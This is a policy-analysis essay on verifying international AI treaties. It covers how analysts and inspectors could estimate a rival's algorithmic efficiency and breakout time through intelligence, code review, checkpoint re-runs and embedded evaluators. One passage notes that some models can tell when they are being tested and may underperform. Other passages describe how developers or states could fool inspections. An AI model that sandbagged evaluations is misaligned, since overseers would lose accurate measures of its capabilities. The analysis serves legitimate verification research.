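Hiring and procurement records show where a rival's research effort is going. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and recruitment, and Koopmanschap and Barten include monitoring researchers' employment among the ways to look for hidden sites. The group to watch is fairly small: Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. If half a dozen specialists in training data leave their jobs within a few months and nobody can say where they went, an analyst could reasonably suspect a project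 on data. Unusual purchases of text or expert-written problems would be another clue. These records might reach the analyst within weeks, but they measure only what went into the research, so they look the same whether it produced a tenfold gain or a year of failed experiments. A state can also hide its hiring by employing researchers through a company in another field.

Monitoring publications costs even less. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and Scher thinks the practice would carry over easily to AI. A paper can reveal a method outright. A lack of papers can also be a clue, but an ambiguous one, since a laboratory that stops publishing on optimisers may have found a better one or may just have more cautious lawyers. Under a treaty that restricts research, a lack of papers would be almost worthless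 as evidence, because every compliant laboratory would stop publishing on the same subjects.

### Intercepts and insiders

Intercepted messages and files could contain the multiplier itself. Researchers routinely compare a new method with their previous recipe, and an internal chart showing that the new recipe matches the old score with a third of the compute directly measures a threefold gain. An agency with continuous access to a laboratory's network might see the chart within days of its creation. The Institute for Progress, an American policy research organisation, recommended in August 2026 that US agencies collect intelligence on Chinese laboratories' executives, research leads and IT systems, and on the companies that supply their IT.

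Intercepts can also be misleading, because engineers oversell results to their managers and a state that suspects surveillance can plant false files. The Institute for Progress recommends something similar for the United States: counterintelligence operations to "track and mislead" industrial spies. If American laboratories might do this, an analyst has to assume that a rival's would too.

A recruited staff member can answer follow-up questions, such as which model a chart used as its baseline, and may be able to explain the method. But recruiting someone on the right team could take years, and a secretive project would keep its teams apart, so someone who designs the architecture may know nothing about the data. Gains from different teams also overlap, so if two sources each report a twofold gain, the combined gain may be well below fourfold.

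Inspectors could also question researchers openly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and contradictions between people who worked on the same project can expose a lie. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but the researcher would then be less likely to speak candidly about a state project. Polygraphs wouldn't solve this problem. The CIA and NSA require them for all personnel, but scientists have not established that they screen people reliably. And if the treaty limits only chips, a better recipe wouldn't violate it, so a researcher could refuse to discuss the recipe as a trade secret.

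The same gap affects whistleblowers, because they report violations. If the treaty bans research into better methods, somebody who knows of a secret advance has a violation to report, and could describe both the method and how large the advance is. If the treaty limits only compute, a whistleblower would probably come forward about hidden chips, and mention methods only if asked. Scher proposes anonymous channels, asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family, and payment modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. That programme gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation might not produce a fine, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. Rewards also attract people with invented stories, and governments can't count on a whistleblower coming forward when they need one.

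The chance that someone talks depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider independently has a 2% chance of coming forward in a given year. A project of 20 people would then have a 33% chance of exposure that year, and one of 200 people a 98% chance. Assuming independence probably overstates the chance of exposure, because a state would choose people for their loyalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason, although they are among the measures governments could set up soonest.

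Sources that rely on people would all become less useful if AI systems did the research. A covert project could replace most of its staff with copies of a model running on its own chips. In the 2% example, cutting the staff from 200 to 20 reduces the annual chance of exposure by two thirds. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. Intercepts would be less affected because the experiments would still produce files.

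### From a method to a multiplier

Some methods can be described in a sentence, like DeepSeek's idea of having a model predict two tokens at a time. Anyone who heard this could try it, but years of satellite images of the developer's building would reveal nothing about it. One well-placed source can therefore be more useful than a large surveillance programme. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and hard to secure.

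Other recipes are less compact. If most recent progress has come from data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, part of a rival's advantage may be in a dataset of trillions of tokens and the software that filtered it. A source's one-paragraph description of the filter could leave out most of what made it work.

A description of the method is also more useful than a claim about the size of its effect because the analyst's government can test it. The government can train small models with and without the method and measure the difference, and in many cases eight H100s and a few days would be enough. The result doesn't depend on the source's honesty, but it does depend on scale. A rival could exploit this by leaking a method that works in small models and fails in large ones. It could also leak a real but minor method to draw attention away from a better one.

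Suppose the analyst estimates *a* = 3 for a rival's published recipe, which gives a breakout time of 241 days in the 20,000-chip example. A source then describes an unpublished method, and tests on small models show a twofold gain. If that gain holds in a large run, the multiplier becomes 6 and the breakout time falls to about 120 days. If the gain shrinks to 1.2-fold, the breakout time is 201 days. An analyst who has only the small tests should report a range of about 120 to 201 days, and should also report 241 days if the rival may not have adopted the method.

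### Learning a method also means having it

Learning a rival's training method, unlike counting its missiles, gives a country something its own developers could use immediately. Suppose each side has 20,000 chips and their training methods have efficiency multipliers of 1 and 3, so their breakout times are 723 and 241 days. If the less efficient side obtains the other's method, its analysts can estimate the rival's efficiency much better, but its own breakout time also falls to 241 days, which leaves less time for the treaty to work.

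The rival would probably see such collection as theft, whatever its purpose. An agency could try to limit the damage by giving the analyst only the measured multiplier and keeping the method from its own country's developers, but the rival could not check that it had done so. Other treaty members would also have trouble checking the estimate, since Baker and colleagues list among the drawbacks of national intelligence that it is hard for third parties to verify.

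Theft by the rival also gives the analyst evidence about what the rival knows. The Washington Times (2025) reported a finding by the consultancy Gladstone AI that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Gladstone based this on interviews, including some with laboratory staff and intelligence officers, and outsiders can't check it. If it is even partly right, an American analyst shouldn't assume that Chinese methods are much worse than American methods from a few months earlier, even if nothing in China's publications shows that its developers know those methods. If a counterintelligence service established exactly which files were stolen from a laboratory, the analyst would have a list of methods the rival almost certainly has, though not proof that it uses them.

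Suspected distillation can also be hard to confirm. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained its models on ChatGPT's outputs, and the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* reports that other experts consider this difficult to prove. Whether it happened affects the multiplier, because distillation makes a recipe look more efficient than it is. A source inside DeepSeek could have confirmed or refuted the claim.

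### What American observers made of DeepSeek

No intelligence agency seems to have published an estimate of a Chinese developer's efficiency multiplier, so there is only indirect public evidence of how good such estimates are. DeepSeek, the best-known case, gives little reason for confidence in them. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said American agencies were "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025).

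The classified record of what agencies knew about DeepSeek may look better than the public one. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, mentions reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. But senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the models surprised them, so any early warning probably didn't reach the people who needed it. There were also public clues. Chinese media had profiled the company in detail since 2023, private analysts were writing about it, and earlier in 2024 DeepSeek had published a paper on V2, the model on which it largely based V3. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Congress that the first American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's account of its own capabilities, which he blamed on a lack of technical staff in government (*Written Testimony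 of Tim Fist*, 2025). Agencies that overlooked a published method would presumably find a secret one harder to detect, unless they put far more effort into looking.

Outside judgements of DeepSeek varied a lot after it became well known. The intelligence specialist Chip Usher told The Cipher Brief that, according to published reports, DeepSeek had used about 50,000 H800 chips. That may have been the company's whole stock, since *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that V3 was trained on 2,048. An analyst who took 50,000 as the size of the training run, and kept the run's length the same, would overestimate its compute 24-fold and put V3's efficiency multiplier relative to Llama at about 0.5 instead of 11.6.

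While American commentators were dismissing DeepSeek's claims, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded, more accurately, that its innovations were real and that all of them were improvements to algorithms and architecture, as Fortune (2025) reported. The published weights and chip-hours are consistent with his conclusion. He didn't need secret sources to reach it, but he said little in the article about the size of the gain.

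Estimates of China's overall lag were less consistent. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence company, estimated from public model rankings that Chinese developers were three to six months behind, while Fist estimated that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind. Under the assumptions of the earlier lag example, increasing the lag from three months to eight lowers the multiplier from 5.1 to 1.6.

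American agencies have since given AI more attention. It was a major theme of their annual threat assessment in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But the work still seems scattered, judging by the reforms outsiders propose. The Institute for Progress wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, where people who run human sources would work beside people who handle intercepts. Analysts would have access to all the raw material, and the agencies would hire private AI specialists to help interpret it. Specialists are especially important for estimating efficiency, because an intercepted chart of training losses is of little use to someone who can't tell whether an improvement came from a better training recipe or a faster cluster. Intelligence staff also face heavy bureaucratic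 hurdles before they can talk to American companies about the technology, according to The Cipher Brief.

In a separate recommendation, the Institute for Progress says the agencies should find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. If governments reached an agreement before the technology for monitoring chips was ready, the agencies would probably play a large part in certifying the other side's compliance. Neither recommendation includes estimating algorithmic efficiency, so an agency could carry out both and still have no figure for *a*.

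## Inspecting training code and testing models with the developer's cooperation

A treaty could require developers to show inspectors their code, records and models, whereas an analyst who relies on spies may wait years for a source on the right team. Besides its eight mechanisms against covert projects, Scher's catalogue has 12 for organisations that declare themselves to inspectors and five for checking what declared chips are doing. Three of these could help measure efficiency: testing models for capability gains that the declared inputs don't explain, reviewing training code, and placing auditors in laboratories. Baker and colleagues add the option of re-running part of a declared training run. Both papers are about catching violations, so their methods mostly give yes-or-no answers, but the analyst needs a numerical estimate of efficiency.

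### Gains that the declared compute does not explain

In a gain test, the developer declares how much compute it used to train a model, and inspectors check this against their record of its chip-hours. The inspectors use reference models to predict how well a model trained with that much compute should score. Evaluators then test the developer's model and estimate how much compute the reference models' recipe would have needed to reach the same score. Outsiders can do something similar with a released model, but inspectors with access could test it before release and would have a declared compute figure to compare with the result.

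Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and its model scores as if the reference recipe had used 4 × 10^25 (illustrative figures). The fourfold gain is a product of several factors:

observed gain = recipe × hidden compute × distillation × forecast error

Any one of four explanations could account for the whole result. The developer's recipe could be four times as efficient as the reference recipe. An outdated reference would be enough to explain that, since the field improves fourfold in 15 months at a rate of threefold a year, and in about seven months at tenfold a year. The developer could have used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on hidden chips, which the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would supply in 43 days. It could have used distillation, since the declaration leaves out the teacher's compute. Or the inspectors' prediction could have been too low.

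Errors of this size may be common. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, about one model in six gets at least four times as much from its compute as a typical model. The share is probably lower among frontier models. If the standard deviation of their efficiency were only a factor of two, the share would be one in 44.

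Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that this developer used hidden compute, and that a run with hidden compute would show a fourfold gain half the time. If one in six honest runs would also show a fourfold gain, finding that gain raises the probability of hidden compute to 14%. If only one in 44 honest runs would, the probability rises to 54%. Either figure would justify an inquiry, but neither would be enough for a government to reasonably declare a breach. Scher also concludes that test results can only show a need for further investigation. He lists 12 methods for declared organisations in rough order of priority, and this one is eleventh.

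The inquiry would have to look for different evidence for each explanation.

| Explanation | What inspectors could check | Breach of a treaty that limits only compute? |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient recipe | training code and the developer's own comparisons | no |
| Hidden compute | whether the declared run really produces the model | yes |
| Distillation | training data and records of queries to other models | no, unless the treaty restricts it |
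| Forecast error | more tests and better reference models | no |

If the treaty also restricts research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, a new recipe could be a breach too. The gain test would then be more useful for enforcement, because inspectors would not need to tell the first two explanations apart before acting. They would still have to rule out a bad forecast, and Scher notes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting a model's capabilities from what went into it.

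The model's score can also be too low. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, and Scher knows of no evaluation technique that reliably copes with this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is inadequate (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). An underperforming model makes the gain look too small, so a normal result doesn't clear the developer.

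A dishonest developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification describes a partial remedy, in which a secure area of the chip runs the test and confirms that the weights match those from training or deployment. Existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from faking the results.

### Reviewing the training code

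Scher suggests that developers submit all the code for training runs on monitored clusters, or at least for runs above some size. An AI reviewer would look for new methods relevant to frontier models. It would then give inspectors a short finding, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm, without showing them the algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the right review takes place every time and that nobody has manipulated the reviewer.

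These inspections could restrict even covert projects that the inspectors never see. A secret laboratory with a few hundred chips might discover a better method but would want a much larger cluster for the final training run. If it used a declared cluster, the review could expose the method. To avoid that, it would have to do the run on hidden chips, where the breakout formula has a much smaller R. However, this protection disappears in an open breakout, because a state that has expelled the inspectors can run any code on its declared chips.

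Inspectors could measure how much a new method helps in small models, but the gain might grow or shrink in a large run, as it might for a method that a spy describes. In the Transformer experiments by Gundlach and his co-authors, a test at 10^15 FLOP alone would have understated the advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP by a factor of four.

With the developer's cooperation, inspectors could avoid some of this guesswork by asking for its records of large runs. They could plot loss against compute for the old and new recipes to see how much less compute the new one needed at full scale. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of their prediction errors, has changed over time. An analyst could calculate a rate of efficiency improvement from such data if it included each model's training compute and every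 model had been through the same test.

Reviewing code alone would miss gains from better data, which may be the larger part of the total. Scher thinks that improvements in data could be hard to detect, and that methods for proving which data trained a particular model need more research. Inspectors could enforce a simple rule, such as a limit on synthetic text, by running software that detects AI writing. Measuring the benefit of better filtering would again mean training models on the data with and without it.

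### Re-running part of a training run

Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at successive points during training. An inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded code and data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the two sides would have to agree on a tolerance. To stop the developer from rewriting its records afterwards, inspectors would collect a hash of each file during training. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents.

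The developer's cooperation improves an efficiency estimate mainly by making the training compute figure more reliable. Re-running parts of the training would expose a developer that had understated its training tokens, because training on the recorded tokens has to reproduce the recorded changes in the weights. The analyst can then use the confirmed compute to calculate *a* for the declared recipe, including any gains from distillation.

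Re-running everything would double the compute used, so inspectors would take a sample. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take 26,640 chip-hours, or a little over four days on 256 chips of the same type. Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and inspectors re-run ten at random. If 200 segments are false, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one, but if only one is false, the chance is 1%.

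One false segment could be enough to hide a breach. A developer could train a better model on hidden chips and insert its weights at one point in the record, and every later segment would still reproduce correctly. Inspectors could partly counter this by also re-running the segments in which the weights or test scores changed most. Baker and colleagues list the broader problem of code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as unsolved.

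Neither government would trust the other's chips to do the checking, so Baker and colleagues propose using small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements had not yet been built or properly tested against attacks. They expect a state could probably get around the technical measures until that work is much further along, and they recommend pilot programmes with companies.

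### Auditors in the laboratory

Full-time auditors would see efficiency information that finished models and code don't contain. They could read the internal comparisons of training recipes that a spy would be looking for, and ask whether a gain had held in larger models. This might give the analyst a good estimate of the multiplier within days. As a precedent for full-time auditors, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

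AI companies have begun doing something similar, though for a different purpose. Early in 2026, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about the pace of progress. The companies approved which non-public information METR could include in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, frontier companies went further and committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

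Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic is paying for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would also get access. METR's team has six people, and one security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

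OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation. These would supply much of what an efficiency estimate needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a part of training that public reports often describe only vaguely. Apollo's six-person team will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

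These assessments test whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. The companies chose the evaluators and granted access voluntarily. A treaty would need auditors from a rival country, a right of access that the laboratory couldn't withdraw, and permission to report on efficiency. Even then, auditors would see only the laboratories they were in. If a state did its best research in an undeclared building, the auditors' figure for *a* would be a minimum, though more current than one an analyst could get from publications.

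China has no equivalent arrangement. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role during development. A secret state project would not offer a public service, so it seems to fall outside these rules.

### Showing a recipe gives it away

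Inspectors who learn a training recipe can remember it when they go home, which could shorten their own country's breakout time just as a stolen recipe would. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying without revealing so much that it endangers its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this kind of conflict is the main reason arms control is rare.

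The same conflict has already come up between American companies and the evaluators they invited in. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared that evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. Inspectors from a rival government would presumably meet much stronger resistance.

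One response is to automate the inspection so that no foreign inspector sees the training recipe. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes putting simple devices on a data centre's network to record hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the underlying data. Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into a computer with no outside connection. That computer would check the data and release only a finding, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

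For a breakout estimate, the computer could report a range for the efficiency multiplier, *a*. If it reported only that *a* was between 2 and 4, the analyst could narrow the 20,000-chip estimate from 72–723 days to 181–362 without learning the method. The computer would need a reference recipe and enough chips to run the comparison, so it would be harder to build than one that checks for banned code. The rival would still learn that a gain of that size was possible, which might encourage it to look for a similar gain.

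According to the draft, a failed check doesn't show whether the mismatch came from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safer. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for releasing more information until both sides know what happened.

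The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes the opposite in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan's "total research transparency", the United States and China would let the public see nearly all frontier research, including algorithms, code and documentation. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments there, according to a supplement, the *ai 2040 transparency plan*. Model weights and some datasets would stay secret.

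Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would help protect the model's weights. At that rate, copying a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than 11 days, while copying the description of a new training method would take less than a second. An analyst could therefore read the declared recipe and test it at useful scales, but everyone working on a covert project could do the same.

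The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback. It compares total transparency with two more secretive schemes. In "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work behind a security boundary but can go home. In "algorithmic security", they cannot leave or send information out. The group's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak are very rough, and it says its members are not security experts.

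The table applies those estimates to a covert project with 20,000 chips and *a* = 1, after declared laboratories have made their recipes ten times more efficient. The last two columns are illustrative and assume that the leaked share applies to the logarithm of the gain and that the covert project discovers nothing itself.

| Scheme | Estimated share that leaks | Covert project's multiplier | Breakout time |
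|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7 | 155 days |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0 | 245 days |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4 | 524 days |

The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, and expects regulation to improve if outside scientists can examine the evidence. Its main protection against leaks is to stop laboratories from developing new algorithms. That depends on governments agreeing what to ban, often after a discovery has become public. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company publishes early results on models that learn while in use. The governments eventually ban the technique, but the scenario acknowledges that it would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling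 such disputes, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until one gives way. By then, a covert project could already have copied the results.

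## Carrying the uncertainty into breakout time

Publications, tests, spies and inspectors each give the analyst a range for the efficiency multiplier. The chip count and utilisation have ranges too. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty, or whether to react to a suspicious report, needs to know how these ranges affect the breakout time.

### Combining the ranges

The breakout formula multiplies and divides its terms, so it helps to state each error as a factor, such as "within a factor of three either way". Taking logarithms then turns the formula into a sum:

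ln T = ln E* − ln *a* − ln(chips) − ln(peak speed) − ln(utilisation)

When errors are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances. Suppose each error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, and the analyst states every range as a 90% range. If the chip count is right to within a factor f₁, utilisation to within f₂ and efficiency to within f₃, the breakout time is right to within a factor

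F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

Squaring gives the widest range far more weight than the others.

In the example with 20,000 chips and *a* = 3, the central breakout time is 241 days. Suppose the rival has declared these chips and inspectors have counted them. The ranges below are illustrative and treat the target E* as known exactly.

| Term | 90% range, either way | (ln f)² | Share of variance |
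|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | factor of 1.1 | 0.009 | 0.7% |
| Utilisation | factor of 1.3 | 0.069 | 5.4% |
| Efficiency | factor of 3 | 1.207 | 93.9% |
| Breakout time | factor of 3.1 | 1.285 | 100% |

The breakout time is therefore between 78 and 749 days. Multiplying the three factors together would give 56 to 1,034 days, which is too wide because reaching either end would require all three estimates to be at the edge of their ranges in the same direction.

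Better chip inspections would hardly help, since even a perfect count would only narrow the range to 78–746 days. Learning the rival's efficiency to within a factor of two would narrow it to 114–509 days. If a government needs 90 days to respond, there is about an 8% chance that the breakout takes less time than that. If it needs 180 days, the chance is about 34%. The average of 306 days can mislead because it is pulled up by a few very slow breakouts, which are the least worrying.

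### When the chips are hidden

The balance changes for a covert project, because nobody has counted its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before a deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% interval is equivalent to a factor of 3.7 either way, and the corresponding 90% interval to a factor of 5.4.

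Koopmanschap and Barten's survey counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If the world has that many H100-equivalents, the diverted share is 20,000 to 283,000 chips, with a midpoint of about 76,000 on a logarithmic scale. This total is illustrative, since the surveyed chips vary in speed and the AI Futures Project has a much larger future stock in mind. With the earlier target and the same ranges for utilisation and efficiency, the central breakout time is 64 days and the 90% range is 8 to 489 days. The number of diverted chips now accounts for about 69% of the variance, efficiency for 29% and utilisation for 2%.

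In this case the analyst would gain more from finding chips than from studying training methods. Knowing the chip stock to within a factor of two would narrow the range for breakout time to 17–240 days, whereas knowing the efficiency multiplier exactly would still leave a range of about 12–354 days.

That conclusion depends on how wide the chip range is. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 under today's export controls. Each end of that range is only a factor of 2.3 from its geometric midpoint. If the chip range were that narrow, efficiency would again be the larger source of uncertainty, accounting for 60% of the variance against 36% for chips.

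Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 is also large, at about a third of China's compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world total at around 11%, so smuggled chips may already make up nearly 4% of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project's upper figure of 1.4% for the hidden share is compatible with this, because many smuggled chips probably work in ordinary data centres that China could declare, and because the project assumes that Washington carries out its recommended policies competently. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that its authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. Under a treaty with weaker enforcement, the hidden share could be well above 1.4%.

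### Why the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to fail

A breakout of 64 days looks hard to reconcile with the project's own forecast. That forecast, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Most of the difference arises because the formula above estimates the time for a single training run with a known recipe, while the covert project in *AI 2040* has to do the research that leads to superintelligence. In that branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research. One reader objected that without a pause superintelligence would arrive roughly a year later, so the covert project seems to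 need ten years to do one year of work. An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has far less of it.

The reply is plausible under the simple assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A project with a two-hundredth of the compute would then work at about a fourteenth of the speed and take about 14 years to do a year of frontier work, before allowing for methods it copies from others.

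Efficiency matters here because it can be copied. Under the project's preferred policy of total research transparency, most of the declared laboratories' progress would leak. The project expects new architectures and optimisers to spread easily. Huge libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software designed together with particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale should spread less. The project wants regulation to steer companies towards progress that is hard to copy, and wants declared laboratories to advance mainly by adding chips, which don't leak.

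The scenario's estimate, quoted in a reader's comment, is that the covert project has a less than 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough. The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating this way would not be worth it. The reader disagreed because slowing America could be a goal in itself. China might then sign the deal and run a covert project even if it expected the project to fail, so a low chance of success wouldn't imply a low chance of cheating. The estimate is also specific to that scenario and its half a million chips, so an analyst who thought the hidden stock could be several times larger would need a new estimate.

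A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres largely irrelevant. Someone else thought this was unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute.

The bell curve used above, with *a* centred on 3 and known to within a factor of three, gives a hundredfold jump a chance of less than one in a hundred billion. That is too low, given that Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15% once AI systems do the research. An analyst should treat a breakthrough as a separate scenario with its own probability. In the declared-chip example, a 5% chance of a hundredfold jump raises the chance of a breakout in under 90 days from 8% to 12%.

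### Uncertainty about the target

So far we have treated E* as exact. We can know it fairly well if the treaty prohibits a capability that an existing model has and somebody knows how that model was trained. For a capability that nobody has reached, E* is mostly guesswork.

If the analyst knows E* only to within a factor of ten either way, the range for the breakout time in the declared-chip case widens from 78–749 days to 19 days–8.5 years. E* then accounts for 80% of the variance, so even perfect knowledge of the rival's recipe would narrow the range only a little.

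Comparisons of breakout times are much more reliable than absolute estimates. If two rivals are pursuing the same capability, E* is the same for both, so an error in it doesn't affect the ratio of their breakout times. An analyst could reasonably say that a rival's breakout time has halved since last year while having little idea whether it fell from two years to one or from 60 days to 30.

### Errors that are not independent

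The formula for combining ranges assumes that an error in one term says nothing about the others. If the errors in *a* and in the number of chips are correlated, the variance gains an extra term:

variance of ln T = (sum of the separate variances) + 2 × ρ × σ(*a*) × σ(chips)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each logarithm and ρ is their correlation. A positive correlation is plausible for a covert project, because a state whose agents are good at smuggling chips may also be good at stealing methods, and because some improvements help more in larger runs. With ρ = 0.5, the hidden-chip range widens from 8–489 days to about 6–740 days. The correlation could also be negative if developers with few chips work harder on efficiency. With ρ = −0.5, the range narrows to 14–289 days.

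An error in the reference model's training compute cancels out if the analyst uses that figure to set both *a* and E*. Suppose the analyst estimates *a* by dividing the reference model's training compute by the rival's, and sets E* at ten times the reference model's compute. If the reference figure is twice the true value, *a* and E* are both double their correct values, and the breakout time is unaffected. This is useful when the reference is a closed model whose compute outsiders have to guess.

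Correlation between sources is more often a problem. Suppose two sources each estimate *a* to within a factor of three. If their errors are independent, averaging their logarithms narrows this to a factor of 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rely on the same database or company report, averaging narrows it only to a factor of 2.8. An analyst who treats the sources as independent will then be much too confident.

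### Updating on new evidence

When a new estimate arrives, the analyst can average it with the old one on the logarithmic scale, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose the estimate for the declared-chip rival is *a* = 3 to within a factor of three, and inspectors then run a test that gives *a* = 6 to within a factor of two. The combined estimate is 4.9 to within a factor of 1.8, and the range for the breakout time narrows from 78–749 days to 77–281 days.

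The test has ruled out most of the slow breakouts but left the fast end of the range unchanged. A government planning for the worst case would therefore have little reason to change its plans, while one relying on the central estimate would see it fall from 241 days to 147.

Some evidence, such as a rival's published recipe, sets only a minimum for *a*. If *a* = 3 is a minimum, the analyst should discard the lower half of the bell curve. The central estimate then rises to 4.7, which shortens the estimated breakout time from 241 days to 154 without any new information about the rival.

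### Gan's model of the response window

A breakout range doesn't tell a government how much time it needs. Gan tries to derive a minimum from the incentives on both sides. In the pause he models, the trailing country secretly continues. This follower's capability grows through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. Writing G for the gap, δ for that monthly share and r for the speed of the follower's own research, the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader is

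catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ × G / r)

This simple version holds r constant. In the full model, own research speeds up as the follower's compute and capability grow.

Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then chooses r and δ to match them. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Catching up takes twice as long as the lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

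The rest of the model is a game with assumed payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on similar reasoning. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* holds that deterrence depends on the likelihood of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught, so inspectors don't have to make every covert job impossible.

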